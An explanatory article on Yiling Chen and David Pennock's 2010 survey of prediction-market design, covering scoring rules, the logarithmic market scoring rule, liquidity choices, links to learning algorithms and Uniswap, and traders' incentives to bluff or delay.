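# Yiling Chen and David Pennock's survey "Designing Markets for Prediction"

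## What the survey set out to do

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010), by Yiling Chen and David Pennock, is an eleven-page survey of prediction mechanisms, which are sets of rules that pay people for information about an uncertain event. The best-known kind is the prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, so that the trading price can serve as a forecast. Chen and Pennock are computer scientists who had, between them, designed several of the mechanisms they review. At the time, Chen was an assistant professor at Harvard, and Pennock led a group on algorithmic economics at Yahoo! Research in New York.

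The survey appeared in the Winter 2010 issue of AI Magazine, which goes to every member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to the magazine's *About the Journal*, its articles should have little technical content and be clear to readers who work outside the subject. Chen and Pennock therefore give the main formulas but state most theorems in words and leave the proofs to the works they cite.

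The survey appeared in a special issue on algorithmic game theory, which studies self-interested agents using tools from game theory and computer science. Guest editors Edith Elkind and Kevin Leyton-Brown grouped the six articles under game playing (poker and pool), social choice, and mechanism design in their *Introduction to the AI Magazine Special Issue on Algorithmic Game Theory*. They put Chen and Pennock's survey under social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's views, along with an article on vote manipulation. In their account, a prediction market combines views implicitly, whereas an election does so explicitly.

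Chen and Pennock start from mechanism design, which they introduce as "inverse game theory". A game theorist takes a game and works out what will happen in it, while a mechanism designer, like an engineer, picks the outcome first and looks for a game that produces it. Mechanism design describes the article better than the editors' heading does, since most of the article concerns the choice of rules and payments.

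The editors also write that AI researchers do not take a computational hardness result (proof that a problem probably has no method that solves every large case in reasonable time) as an insurmountable roadblock. These researchers tend instead to look for practical methods that work with limited resources. Chen and Pennock share this attitude. They report many hardness results about bets on combinations of events but still recommend building markets for these bets, with approximate prices.

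### A contract on avian flu

Chen and Pennock open with the example of a contract that pays $1 if avian flu is confirmed in the United States before March 31, 2011, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 40% buys, because she expects a payout of 40 cents. One who puts it at 20% sells, because she collects 30 cents now and expects to pay out 20. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down, and everyone who moves it has money at stake. They conclude that the price "approximately represents a real-time consensus forecast for the event".

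CIDRAP's 2007 news report *Iowa group bets on market to predict pandemics* describes one such market, on whether a human case of the H5N1 strain would occur in Hong Kong before July 1. "Yes" contracts stood at 43 cents, interpreted in the report as a 43% chance. Philip Polgreen of the University of Iowa warned against giving the figure much weight because only a small test group was trading.

Economists disagree about how closely a prediction market's price approximates traders' average belief. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered risk-neutral traders, who care only about their average payoff and so stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three contracts. A seller risks 67 cents on each contract, so a dollar covers only one and a half. If budgets are equal, supply meets demand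 only when there are twice as many sellers as buyers, which means that two thirds of the traders think the event is less likely than 33%. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, show that in Manski's model the average belief of all traders can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p² at price p, or from 11% to 55% at 33 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely bet everything they own. In their basic model the value of an extra dollar falls as a trader gets richer (utility is the logarithm of wealth). A trader with wealth y and belief q then wants to hold

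y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts at price p, where a negative number means a sale. The holdings of all traders must add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves p equal to the average belief, weighted by wealth. Take two traders with $100 each and beliefs of 20% and 40%. The price settles at 30 cents, and one sells the other about 48 contracts. If the more confident trader has $300 instead, the price settles at 35 cents.

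The market price exactly equals the traders' average belief only when traders have logarithmic utility or some special symmetry holds. For other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the two are usually within about a percentage point of each other when beliefs are moderately spread out. The gap is largest for prices near zero and one.

An average of beliefs can be wrong, so one has to check it against what happened. Chen and Pennock could cite early studies in which markets often beat other forecasting methods. Researchers now have far more data. Bürgi and colleagues collected over 300,000 prices from 2021 to 2025 from Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange. Events with higher prices happened more often, and the forecasts improved as closing time approached. But buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. This reflects the favourite–longshot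 bias, long familiar from racetracks, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced.

The size of the bias depends partly on how the trades are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large exchange, in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. When they pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar, but the estimate was too noisy to exclude zero. The same purchases gained 4 cents per dollar when they grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally.

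Timing may also matter. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and hockey games. Between four hours and half an hour before a market closed, prices closely matched the frequency of wins. In the last ten minutes, contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that traders on the losing side overpay for insurance, but acknowledges that other explanations are possible. One is that the analysis sorts trades by time remaining, which traders do not know in advance in a tight game. When a hockey team ties the game late and forces overtime, the trades made just before its comeback no longer fall in the final ten minutes, which leaves the trades where no comeback occurred. The change in the last ten minutes is therefore weaker evidence of mispricing than it looks.

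In practice, when a market is some way from closing, a price of 50 cents is a decent probability estimate, but a price of 3 cents is suspect.

### Paying one forecaster

Chen and Pennock begin their technical account with a simpler case than a market, in which an operator pays a single expert for a forecast. The expert reports a probability for each possible outcome. Once the outcome is known, a formula called a scoring rule calculates her payment from her report and the outcome. The rule is proper if a risk-neutral expert maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report lowers her expected payment.

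A simple rule can fail this test. Suppose the operator pays the expert, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80%, she expects to receive 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.80 dollars, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

The logarithmic scoring rule removes the temptation. If outcome i occurs, the expert who gave it probability rᵢ receives

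sᵢ(r) = aᵢ + b log(rᵢ), with b > 0.

Set b = 1 and the constants aᵢ to zero, use natural logarithms, and take the same expert. Her expected score for each of three reports is:

- report 0.8: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.500
- report 0.9: 0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 0.1 = −0.545
- report 0.7: 0.8 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.3 = −0.526

Whatever the expert believes, she maximizes her expected score by reporting it honestly. With belief p and report r, the expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. Overstating her confidence raises her score a little in the likely case and lowers it a lot in the unlikely one. For example, if she believes 0.8 but reports 0.9, she scores −2.303 instead of −1.609 when the event doesn't happen.

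The operator can offset the negative scores by adding a constant. If the constant is 2, for example, the honest expert expects a score of 1.500. The constant does not affect what she should report, because she receives it whatever she reports. Doubling the factor b doubles both what she loses by a careless or dishonest report and the sums the operator has to put at risk. At any b, an expert who gives an outcome probability zero and then sees it happen has a score of minus infinity.

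If the operator paid several experts separately, he would pay repeatedly for the same knowledge. Chen and Pennock describe an alternative, a shared scoring rule, which rewards each expert only for doing better than the others. Suppose two experts report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for an event under the logarithmic rule. If the event happens, the expert who reported 0.8 receives log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.288 from the other. If it does not, she pays the other 0.693. Money passes between people who disagree, much as in a market. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, the basis of the most common automated market maker, applies this idea to experts who report one after another.

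### What the designer wants, and what she can give up

Chen and Pennock judge every mechanism by how well it acquires and combines information, and they name five objectives that serve this purpose. Liquidity means that a person with information can be paid for it at any time, even if hardly anyone else is trading. Incentive compatibility means that each participant does best by reporting everything she knows, honestly and at once. Expressiveness means that people can state their information in the form in which they hold it. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win between 269 and 312 electoral votes should be able to bet on that range directly, without a separate trade on each of the 44 numbers. Computational tractability means that the operator can compute prices and payments in reasonable time. Individual rationality means that people are better off taking part than staying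 away.

These aims conflict. The more freely people can phrase their bets, the harder the prices are to compute, and a mechanism that always offers a trade can lose money.

Chen and Pennock say that the usual goals of mechanism design matter less in a prediction mechanism. Social efficiency, which means making the participants as well off as possible, is central to an auction because an auction is meant to get the goods to whoever values them most. In a prediction mechanism, trade is only a means of getting people to reveal what they know. Revenue and a balanced budget also matter less, because an operator who wants information may be willing to pay for it, as she would for a poll. The mechanism therefore has to outperform polls, statistical models and other ways of buying a forecast.

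An operator may also accept a loss to give people a reason to trade. When traders bet only against each other, some can win only what others lose. A rational trader should then suspect that anyone who wants the other side of her bet knows something she doesn't, and decline. Economists call this the no-trade theorem. If the operator adds money, informed people as a group can expect to gain. The Iowa researchers subsidized their flu market directly by giving participants educational grants of $100 to trade with (Ho, Nelson and colleagues, 2022, *A Prediction Market For H5n1 Influenza Compared With Statistical Forecasting Model*).

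All this assumes a sponsor who values the forecast. A commercial exchange has to make money. Kalshi, for example, charged anyone who accepted an offer a fee of up to 1.75 cents per contract, before rounding, in the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied.

Four years earlier, the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) had set out the field's problems differently in *Five Open Questions about Prediction Markets*. They asked how markets can attract uninformed traders, how to write contracts that are both interesting and enforceable, how to limit manipulation, whether prices are reliable for small probabilities, and how to tell correlation from causation. Like Chen and Pennock, they begin from the no-trade theorem, but they expect the money that makes trading worthwhile to come mainly from traders who bet for fun, from overconfidence or to hedge a risk. In the version of their essay in Hahn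 and Tetlock's volume *Information Markets*, they also allow for subsidies, but warn that traders might game some schemes built on a money-losing market maker. Chen and Pennock centre their survey on such a market maker, and much of the mathematics they report serves to bound its losses.

The survey's engineering approach leaves out disputes over what a contract means, which no payment formula can resolve. One of the economists' examples is a contract on the exchange TradeSports about whether Yasser Arafat would leave the Palestinian state by the end of 2005. When he fell ill in 2004, traders argued over whether going to Paris for medical treatment counted as leaving, and whether dying did. The exchange decided that only death counted. Chen and Pennock assume that their markets have an outcome that someone can reliably establish afterwards. Where there is no such outcome, they turn to peer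 prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports with other people's.

The economists list their open problems, but Chen and Pennock mention theirs throughout the text. One is how to choose the parameter b, which sets both how fast prices change and how much the operator can lose. Another is how strategic traders behave in equilibrium when they have certain kinds of private information. The survey also leaves open whether the equilibria assumed in the theorems on information aggregation exist, and how to approximate the prices of combination bets without letting traders extract unlimited profit.

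## Building an automated market maker

Most prediction markets in 2010 used an order book, which matches people who want to buy with people who want to sell. In a small market, this can fail even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a doctor thinks the survey's avian flu contract is worth 80 cents, and the only offer to sell is at 90 cents. She doesn't trade, so the price doesn't reflect what she has seen in her clinic. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues observed in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker* (2010) that some contracts on Intrade, then one of the largest prediction markets, attracted millions of dollars, but thousands of others traded so little that they revealed hardly any information.

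Adding well-informed traders may not help, because of the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. If traders start with the same beliefs about the flu, are risk neutral and differ only in the information they have received since, each will distrust the other's offer and decline it. Order books depend on traders who are less careful or bet for fun, and a designer who cannot count on them has to put in her own money.

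An automated market maker is a way to subsidize a prediction market. It quotes a price at all times and takes the other side of every trade, so even a lone trader can act on what she knows. The operator can lose money this way, and much of the design work is limiting that loss.

### From a scoring rule to a price

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule in 2003. The operator posts an initial forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced, so she makes money only if hers scores higher. In the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from r to r′ receives b log(r′/r) if that outcome occurs, where b is a positive constant.

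The flu contract has b = 100 and an initial forecast of 50%. The doctor believes the probability of an outbreak is 80%, so she raises the forecast to 80%. If the outbreak comes, she receives 100 × log(0.8/0.5) = $47.00. If it doesn't, she pays $91.63, because her trade lowered the probability of no outbreak from 50% to 20%. Given her belief, her expected profit is $19.27. Because the scoring rule is proper, no other forecast would give her a higher expected profit, provided she trades only once.

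A virologist then raises the forecast from 80% to 90%. He gains $11.78 if the outbreak comes and loses $69.31 if it doesn't. The score he pays for the old forecast covers the score that the operator owes the doctor. These payments cancel however many people take part, so the operator owes only the difference between the final forecast's score and the initial one's. In this example, she pays $58.78 if there is an outbreak and collects $160.94 if there isn't. She loses money if the final forecast scores higher than her initial one and makes money if it scores lower.

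The market maker's loss is greatest when traders push the true outcome to 100%. If she starts with equal probabilities for m outcomes, she can lose at most b log m. For the flu contract, this maximum is 100 × log 2 = $69.31. With ten outcomes, it would be $230.26.

Nobody in this account has bought anything. In an earlier paper, from 2007, Chen and Pennock showed that the operator can run the same mechanism by selling shares, each of which pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Let q be the list of how many shares of each outcome traders hold. The cost function of the LMSR is

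C(q) = b log(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₘ/b)),

and a trade costs the change in C. The price of the next tiny fraction of a share is the slope of C:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₘ/b)).

To move the Yes price from 50 to 80 cents, the doctor has to buy 100 × log(0.8/0.2) = 138.6 Yes shares. They cost her 100 × log 5 − 100 × log 2 = $91.63, or 66 cents each on average, because the price rises as she buys. If the outbreak happens, the shares pay $138.63, and she makes a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, she loses the $91.63. She would gain or lose the same amounts under the scoring rule.

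Other cost functions also work. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, proved that prices are never negative and always add up to one exactly when C has three properties: it has a slope everywhere, it never falls as traders buy more shares, and buying one share of every outcome always adds $1 to it. The last property prevents riskless profits. If a Yes share and a No share together cost 95 cents, anyone could buy both and be sure of collecting a dollar.

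Chen and Pennock also describe the dynamic parimutuel market, a design of Pennock's that limits the operator's loss in a different way. As at a racetrack, those who backed the winner divide all the money, but share prices change as people trade. With two outcomes, the pool contains √(q₁² + q₂²) dollars, where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of shares held in each outcome. If traders hold 30 Yes shares and 40 No shares, the pool contains $50. Each Yes share pays $1.67 if Yes wins, and each No share pays $1.25 if No wins. The operator can lose only the money she used to start the pool. The drawback is that a buyer does not know what a winning share will pay, because later purchases change the payout.

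### How large to make b

The operator of an LMSR has to choose b before she knows how many people will trade. The table shows what happens when someone buys 50 shares in a two-outcome market where the price starts at 50 cents.

| b | Price afterwards | Cost of the 50 shares | Operator's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.993 | $43.14 | $6.93 |
| 100 | 0.622 | $28.09 | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | $25.31 | $693.15 |

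If the liquidity parameter b is 10, one modest order makes the event look almost certain, while at 1,000 the price hardly moves, and traders with small budgets may never be able to move it to what they think is right. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". Because b also stays fixed once trading begins, the 1,000,001st dollar moves the price as much as the first, as Othman and colleagues point out.

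The natural remedy is to let b grow with trading, but Othman and colleagues proved that no market maker can react less when trading is heavy while also keeping prices that always add up to one and charging the same for an order however the trader splits it. If splitting an order never changes its cost, all prices are slopes of a single cost function, so an extra No share changes the Yes price by exactly as much as an extra Yes share changes the No price. Selling one share of each therefore changes the Yes price by as much as selling one Yes share changes the sum of the two prices. That sum is always one, so the Yes price doesn't move. The operator can sell a million such pairs, and the next order will move prices by as much as it would have before.

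Othman and colleagues gave up the requirement that prices add up to one. They kept the LMSR's cost function but replaced the constant b with

b(q) = α(q₁ + … + qₘ),

where α is a small positive number. Take two outcomes and α = 0.05. When traders hold 100 shares of each, both prices are 53.5 cents, and an order for 50 more Yes shares drives the Yes price to 98.7 cents. When they hold 1,000 of each, the same order takes it only to 65.3 cents. The prices add up to at most 1 + αm log m, which is $1.07 here. The excess over a dollar works like a bookmaker's margin. It lets the operator make a profit over a wide range of final states, and she can make her worst-case loss as small as she likes by starting with few shares.

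This has two drawbacks, which Li and Vaughan describe in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (2013). First, traders can only buy, because anyone allowed to sell a full set of shares for $1.07 would make seven cents without risk. To bet against an outcome, a trader has to buy shares in all the others. Second, the price becomes a less precise measure of opinion. When both shares cost 53.5 cents, someone who puts the probability anywhere between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to trade, so the operator learns only that opinion lies in that range. Li and Vaughan showed that any design of this general kind loses some information, and that a designer can reduce the loss by accepting a smaller profit.

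In the 2010 design, the operator's margin can't shrink below a level fixed in advance. Othman and Sandholm (2012), in *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings*, built a market maker whose margin falls towards zero as trading grows, while its possible loss stays bounded. They did this by adding a separate charge that shrinks with each trade. The operator still has to choose the initial size of that charge.

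### Prices as a learning algorithm

The survey's main link to machine learning is Chen and Vaughan's result that a market maker of this kind does the same calculation as a well-known family of learning algorithms. In the problem of learning from expert advice, an algorithm assigns a weight to each of several experts. In every round, each expert has a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret per round approaches zero, even when an adversary picks the losses.

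One such algorithm, Weighted Majority, gives an expert with total loss L a weight proportional to exp(−ηL), where η is the learning rate. The LMSR gives an outcome with q shares a price proportional to exp(q/b). The two formulas are the same if one treats each outcome as an expert, counts each share bought as a loss of −1, and sets η = 1/b. Buying Yes shares then counts as evidence for Yes, and b determines how strongly the algorithm reacts to it.

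The operator's loss bound carries over as well. After T rounds, the regret of Weighted Majority with m experts is at most

T/b + b log m.

The term b log m is the LMSR operator's largest possible loss, and T/b reflects how far the weights jump from round to round. Increasing b reduces the jumps but raises the possible loss, so this is the operator's dilemma again. If T is known in advance, b = √(T/log m) balances the two terms, and the regret is at most 2√(T log m). With two outcomes and 10,000 rounds, b is about 120 and the regret per round is below 0.017. A market operator usually can't use this formula because she doesn't know T.

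Chen and Vaughan extended the correspondence to every market maker with a convex cost function, meaning one under which buying a bundle of shares never makes the next such bundle cheaper. Its prices are the probabilities p that maximize

p₁q₁ + … + pₘqₘ − R(p).

The regularizer, R, penalizes extreme forecasts. Without it, all the probability would go to whichever outcome had the most shares, and a single trade could swing the price from one extreme to the other. Algorithms of this form are called Follow the Regularized Leader. For a market scoring rule, R(p) is the score a forecaster with belief p expects from reporting it honestly, so a designer who picks a scoring rule also picks a regularizer.

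Chen and Vaughan suggest that the connection helps explain why markets produce accurate forecasts. The explanation is only partial, because the guarantee concerns how well the prices summarize the trades. It holds even if the traders know nothing, and the prices will reproduce any mistake the traders share.

### From prediction markets to Uniswap

Chen and Pennock had also derived market makers from an imaginary operator who dislikes risk. She has her own beliefs about the event and a utility function for money, and she prices every bet so that her expected utility is the same whether or not the trader accepts. A negative exponential utility function gives the LMSR. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, her largest possible loss no longer depends on the number of outcomes, so she can add outcomes while the market is open.

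Market makers of this family were later used in cryptocurrency trading. Uniswap, the largest exchange of its kind on the Ethereum blockchain, originally held reserves of two assets and accepted any trade that left the product of the two quantities unchanged. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023) proved in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* that every well-behaved exchange of this type corresponds to a prediction market with a cost function, and vice versa. Such exchanges swap assets directly and use no cash, so they treated one share of every outcome as cash, since a full set always pays exactly $1.

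The conversion is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose a Uniswap pool contains 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so that the product is 10,000. A trader brings $100, which buys 100 full sets, and puts them all into the pool. It now contains 200 of each. To restore the product with 200 No shares, it must keep 50 Yes shares, so the trader takes out 150. The price of Yes is now 80 cents. In the LMSR with b = 100, the doctor paid $91.63 for 138.6 shares to reach the same price. The cost function behind the Uniswap version is

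C(q) = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)),

with k = 100 in this case, and k is also the most that the pool can lose. Chen and Pennock had published the same formula in 2007 for their operator with logarithmic utility.

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that a rule that is good at facilitating trade is also good at revealing beliefs. Their theorem covers market makers without fees. The plain conversion has a practical flaw, because an exchange that starts with a limited stock can run out, whereas a prediction market can create unlimited shares. They give a more elaborate conversion that avoids this. *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (Schlegel, Kwaśnicki and Mamageishvili, 2022) identifies the remaining difference between the two traditions. With three or more assets, both the LMSR and Uniswap's rule make the exchange rate between two assets depend only on the stocks of those two,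 but the LMSR uses the difference between the stocks and Uniswap's rule uses their ratio.

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Pennock co-wrote, reports that Uniswap alone has handled more than $3 trillion in trades. Automated market makers have thus become a large business, mostly in a field the survey did not discuss.

### Why the largest exchanges use order books

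In 2010, Chen and Pennock called the LMSR the standard market maker for prediction markets. Inkling Markets, Consensus Point, Yahoo! and Microsoft all used it. But as Othman and colleagues pointed out, most of these markets ran on play money, and a loss in play money costs the operator nothing. In 2026, Manifold uses an automated market maker, while Kalshi and Polymarket, which handle large-scale betting with real money, use order books. Polymarket started with an automated market maker before switching to an order book.

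In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for using an order book instead of an automated market maker. One of the five authors works at Kalshi Research. First, the operator of a market maker has to commit a subsidy to every market in advance. For 10,000 yes-or-no markets with b = 1,000, she would risk up to $6.9 million. Second, the cost function stays fixed after launch, whereas professional traders on an order book change their quotes as soon as news arrives. Third, American derivatives rules, which govern Kalshi, are written for order books. Liquidity-sensitive designs need less subsidy, but they respond to trading volume, not to news.

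After the switch to order books, profit no longer directly measured accuracy. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price to her forecast earns the improvement in the score. On an order book she must decide how much to bet, and even a good forecaster can bet badly. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The market prices are 10, 89 and 1 cent, and a forecaster says 61%, 39% and 0%. By the quadratic score, a common measure of accuracy, her forecast is closer to the truth than the market prices are. But if she bets where she disagrees most with the market, she pays 10 cents for a share in the first outcome, which is worth 5.

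A bad forecaster can also make money. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, the market price implies 50%, and a forecaster estimates 90%. His estimate is further from the truth than the market's, yet each share he buys at 50 cents has an expected value of 60 cents. Under the LMSR with b = 100, however, he would push the price up to 90 cents and lose $29 on average.

Gu and colleagues found a betting rule that restores the link when there is enough liquidity. For the quadratic score, the forecaster bets on each outcome in proportion to the gap between her probability and the price. Her expected profit is her advantage in score, plus a bonus for disagreeing with the market, minus what she loses by moving the price against herself. Under an automated market maker, the bonus and the loss cancel.

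They tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. On an earlier public leaderboard, every AI agent had lost money, although several were more accurate than the market. In simulated trading with the new rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which all scored better than the market, returned 39%, 29% and 27%. A version of GPT-5.5 that scored worse than the market still returned 17% because of the bonus for disagreement. These simulations assume that the bets do not move prices. In a live test on Kalshi, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days, a return of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. This test shows that the rule can work with real fees and spreads at a very small scale.

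Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, argue that the LMSR is still useful alongside the order book. In their model, a professional who leaves a quote on an order book risks selling too cheaply to someone who has just heard the news. She therefore quotes prices outside the range that news is likely to reach, and profits from uninformed buyers who overpay. Informed traders get a better deal from the LMSR, so they trade there.

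The case for an automated market maker is strongest for events with more than two outcomes. An exchange with order books runs a separate yes-or-no market for each candidate in an election, and each market has its own markup. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a full set of shares always costs exactly $1 at current prices. Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes and calculated the cost of buying Yes on every outcome. The cost rose with the number of outcomes, by about 10 cents between two and ten. Nearly all of the increase came from the gap between the buying price and the midpoint of the buying and selling prices. Averaged over the life of each market, the midpoints added up to about $1 regardless of the number of outcomes, but their sum was somewhat above $1 when markets were compared at the same time before closing.

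This is better evidence that order books are expensive for small traders than that they display wrong probabilities. Bundles of unrelated yes-or-no markets reproduced about half of the increase, so splitting one event into several books does not explain that half. The increase disappeared when Zang and colleagues counted only cases in which the latest trade in every book was for at least 100 shares. Their data include no automated market maker, so the model's central prediction, that informed traders would choose the LMSR, remains untested.

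## Getting traders and experts to report honestly

A market scoring rule rewards honesty from anyone who trades only once, but not always from someone who can trade again. Other traders learn from her first report, and she may earn more by misleading them and then correcting their mistakes. This is why Chen and Pennock call market scoring rules only "myopically" incentive compatible.

Suppose Alice and Bob each privately see a fair random bit, 0 or 1, and a contract pays $1 if both bits are 1. The market uses the LMSR and starts at 25%. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice sees a 0, so she knows the event can't happen. If she is honest, she moves the price to zero and earns b log(1/0.75) = 0.29b.

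She could instead raise the price to 50%, as an honest trader with a 1 would. This costs her b log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41b. If Bob has a 0, he moves the price to zero and she can't recover the loss. If he has a 1 and trusts her, he thinks the event is certain and moves the price to, say, 99%, because at 100% he would risk an infinite loss. Alice then returns the price to zero and collects b log(1/0.01) = 4.61b. Bob has a 1 half the time, so the bluff earns her about 1.90b on average, more than six times what she would earn by reporting honestly.

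Bob should expect Alice to bluff. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) solved a version of the game in which Alice can only report honestly or pretend to have a 1. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In one equilibrium with fair bits, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has a 0. Bob allows for this, and when he has a 1 he raises the price only to 75%. Correcting him now earns Alice 1.39b half the time, which just offsets what she gave up by bluffing, so she earns 0.29b on average whether or not she bluffs. The price still misleads anyone who reads it after a bluff.

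### When traders hurry and when they wait

Chen, Pennock, Hanson and five colleagues studied two cases and found that traders' incentive to be honest depends on how their information is related.

In the first, the signals are conditionally independent, meaning they are related only through the outcome. For example, a factory may have used good or poor materials for a batch of products, and each buyer sees whether her own unit breaks in the first month. A unit has a 1% chance of breaking in that month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. In such cases, the LMSR has an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly at the first opportunity. This is the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief.

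The proof treats the market as a contest between Alice and Bob over a fixed expected profit. Each trader reports honestly on her last turn, so the final price reflects everything the two know, and their combined expected profit doesn't depend on the reports that led to that price. Alice therefore does best by leaving Bob as little of the profit as possible. Her honest report makes his signal easier to predict, so he has less information to add.

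Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a user's test reads "high" 80% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. If Alice reports honestly before Bob, she earns 0.13b on average. If she waits until he has reported, she earns only 0.10b, because his report has already revealed part of the information in her reading.

In the second case, the signals are unconditionally independent, so one trader's signal doesn't help predict another's. The two random bits are an example, and votes in an election come close. Alice's report still helps Bob make use of his own signal. Averaged over both values of her bit, she earns 0.22b by reporting honestly at once and 0.35b by leaving the price alone until Bob has traded.

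Chen and colleagues proved that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium in this second case if anyone trades more than once. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. These theorems assume that every signal stays informative whatever the other traders know. The two bits don't satisfy this assumption, because a 0 makes the other bit irrelevant. To discourage delay, they proposed shrinking the payments over time. The price then approaches the fully informed forecast at an exponential rate.

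Jian and Sami (the survey spells Jian's name "Jain") tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in 2010. When the order of trading was fixed, participants manipulated more with unconditionally independent signals than with conditionally independent ones, as the theory predicts. When participants could choose when to trade, this difference disappeared, and the market combined their information less well. Traders on real exchanges also choose when to trade, so the theorems are a better guide to their incentives than to their behavior.

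Michael Ostrovsky found that, even if traders bluff, the price eventually reflects all their information in every equilibrium if the contract and the information satisfy a condition called separability. Roughly, this rules out situations in which every trader agrees with the price although together they know it is wrong. Suppose the contract pays if Alice's and Bob's bits differ. Alice and Bob each think the chance is 50%, whatever bit they see, so the price can stay at 50 cents forever, although they could settle the question by comparing bits. The contract on two 1s doesn't have this problem, because anyone with a 0 disagrees with every price above zero.

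The survey left open what traders do in equilibrium when their signals are unconditionally independent, and whether the equilibria in Ostrovsky's theorem exist.

Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, answered the first question for markets with a fixed order and a finite number of trades. They proved that equilibria exist and that traders delay in all of them. Each trader reveals nothing until the trader whose last turn comes just before hers has finished. In the worst equilibrium, each waits for her own last turn. The closing price is then as good as it could be, but the market is of little use to anyone who needed a forecast earlier. Gao and colleagues left the second question open for unlimited trading, the case Ostrovsky studied.

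Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explained both kinds of behaviour. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because each is worth less once she has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and she needs both numbers to see that. Chen and Waggoner proved that traders whose signals are substitutes hurry to reveal them in every equilibrium, and that traders whose signals are complements wait as long as they can. If signals don't meet their strict definition of substitutes, which also covers partial disclosure, then for some order of trading no equilibrium has every trader reporting immediately.

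Whether two signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner showed that a designer can't always choose a rule that makes traders trade as early as they can. With the contract that pays if two bits differ, for example, knowing one bit is worthless under any scoring rule, while knowing both determines the payoff.

Much real information is neither purely one nor the other. In *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied this case in a game where Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. They showed that the rule Alice would choose for how much to disclose, if she could publicly commit to one, is also an equilibrium when she can't commit, up to a negligible error. The two-player game therefore reduces to a problem about Alice's choice alone. They found fast algorithms for special cases, such as when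 Alice has only a few possible signals, but did not solve even this three-trade game in general.

### Traders who can change the outcome

The discussion so far assumes that traders cannot affect the event they are predicting. Chen and Pennock give the example of a company that runs a market on whether its software will ship on time. Suppose a developer lowers the market's probability of on-time shipping from 80% to 20% in an LMSR with b = 100. She gains $138.63 if the software is late and loses the same amount if it is on time, so she is $277.26 better off if she sabotages the software and makes it late than if it ships on time.

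Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for scoring rules that never reward an expert for harming the company. In this example, the company could promise the developer a bonus of at least $277.26 for shipping on time. Since the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, she still has no reason to lie. But the company has to set the bonus before she trades, so it must cover the most she could gain from any forecast. Everyone else who could delay the software needs a bonus too, so in the worst case the total cost grows in proportion to the number of traders. Their result applies only to markets where each person trades once, which removes the incentive to bluff.

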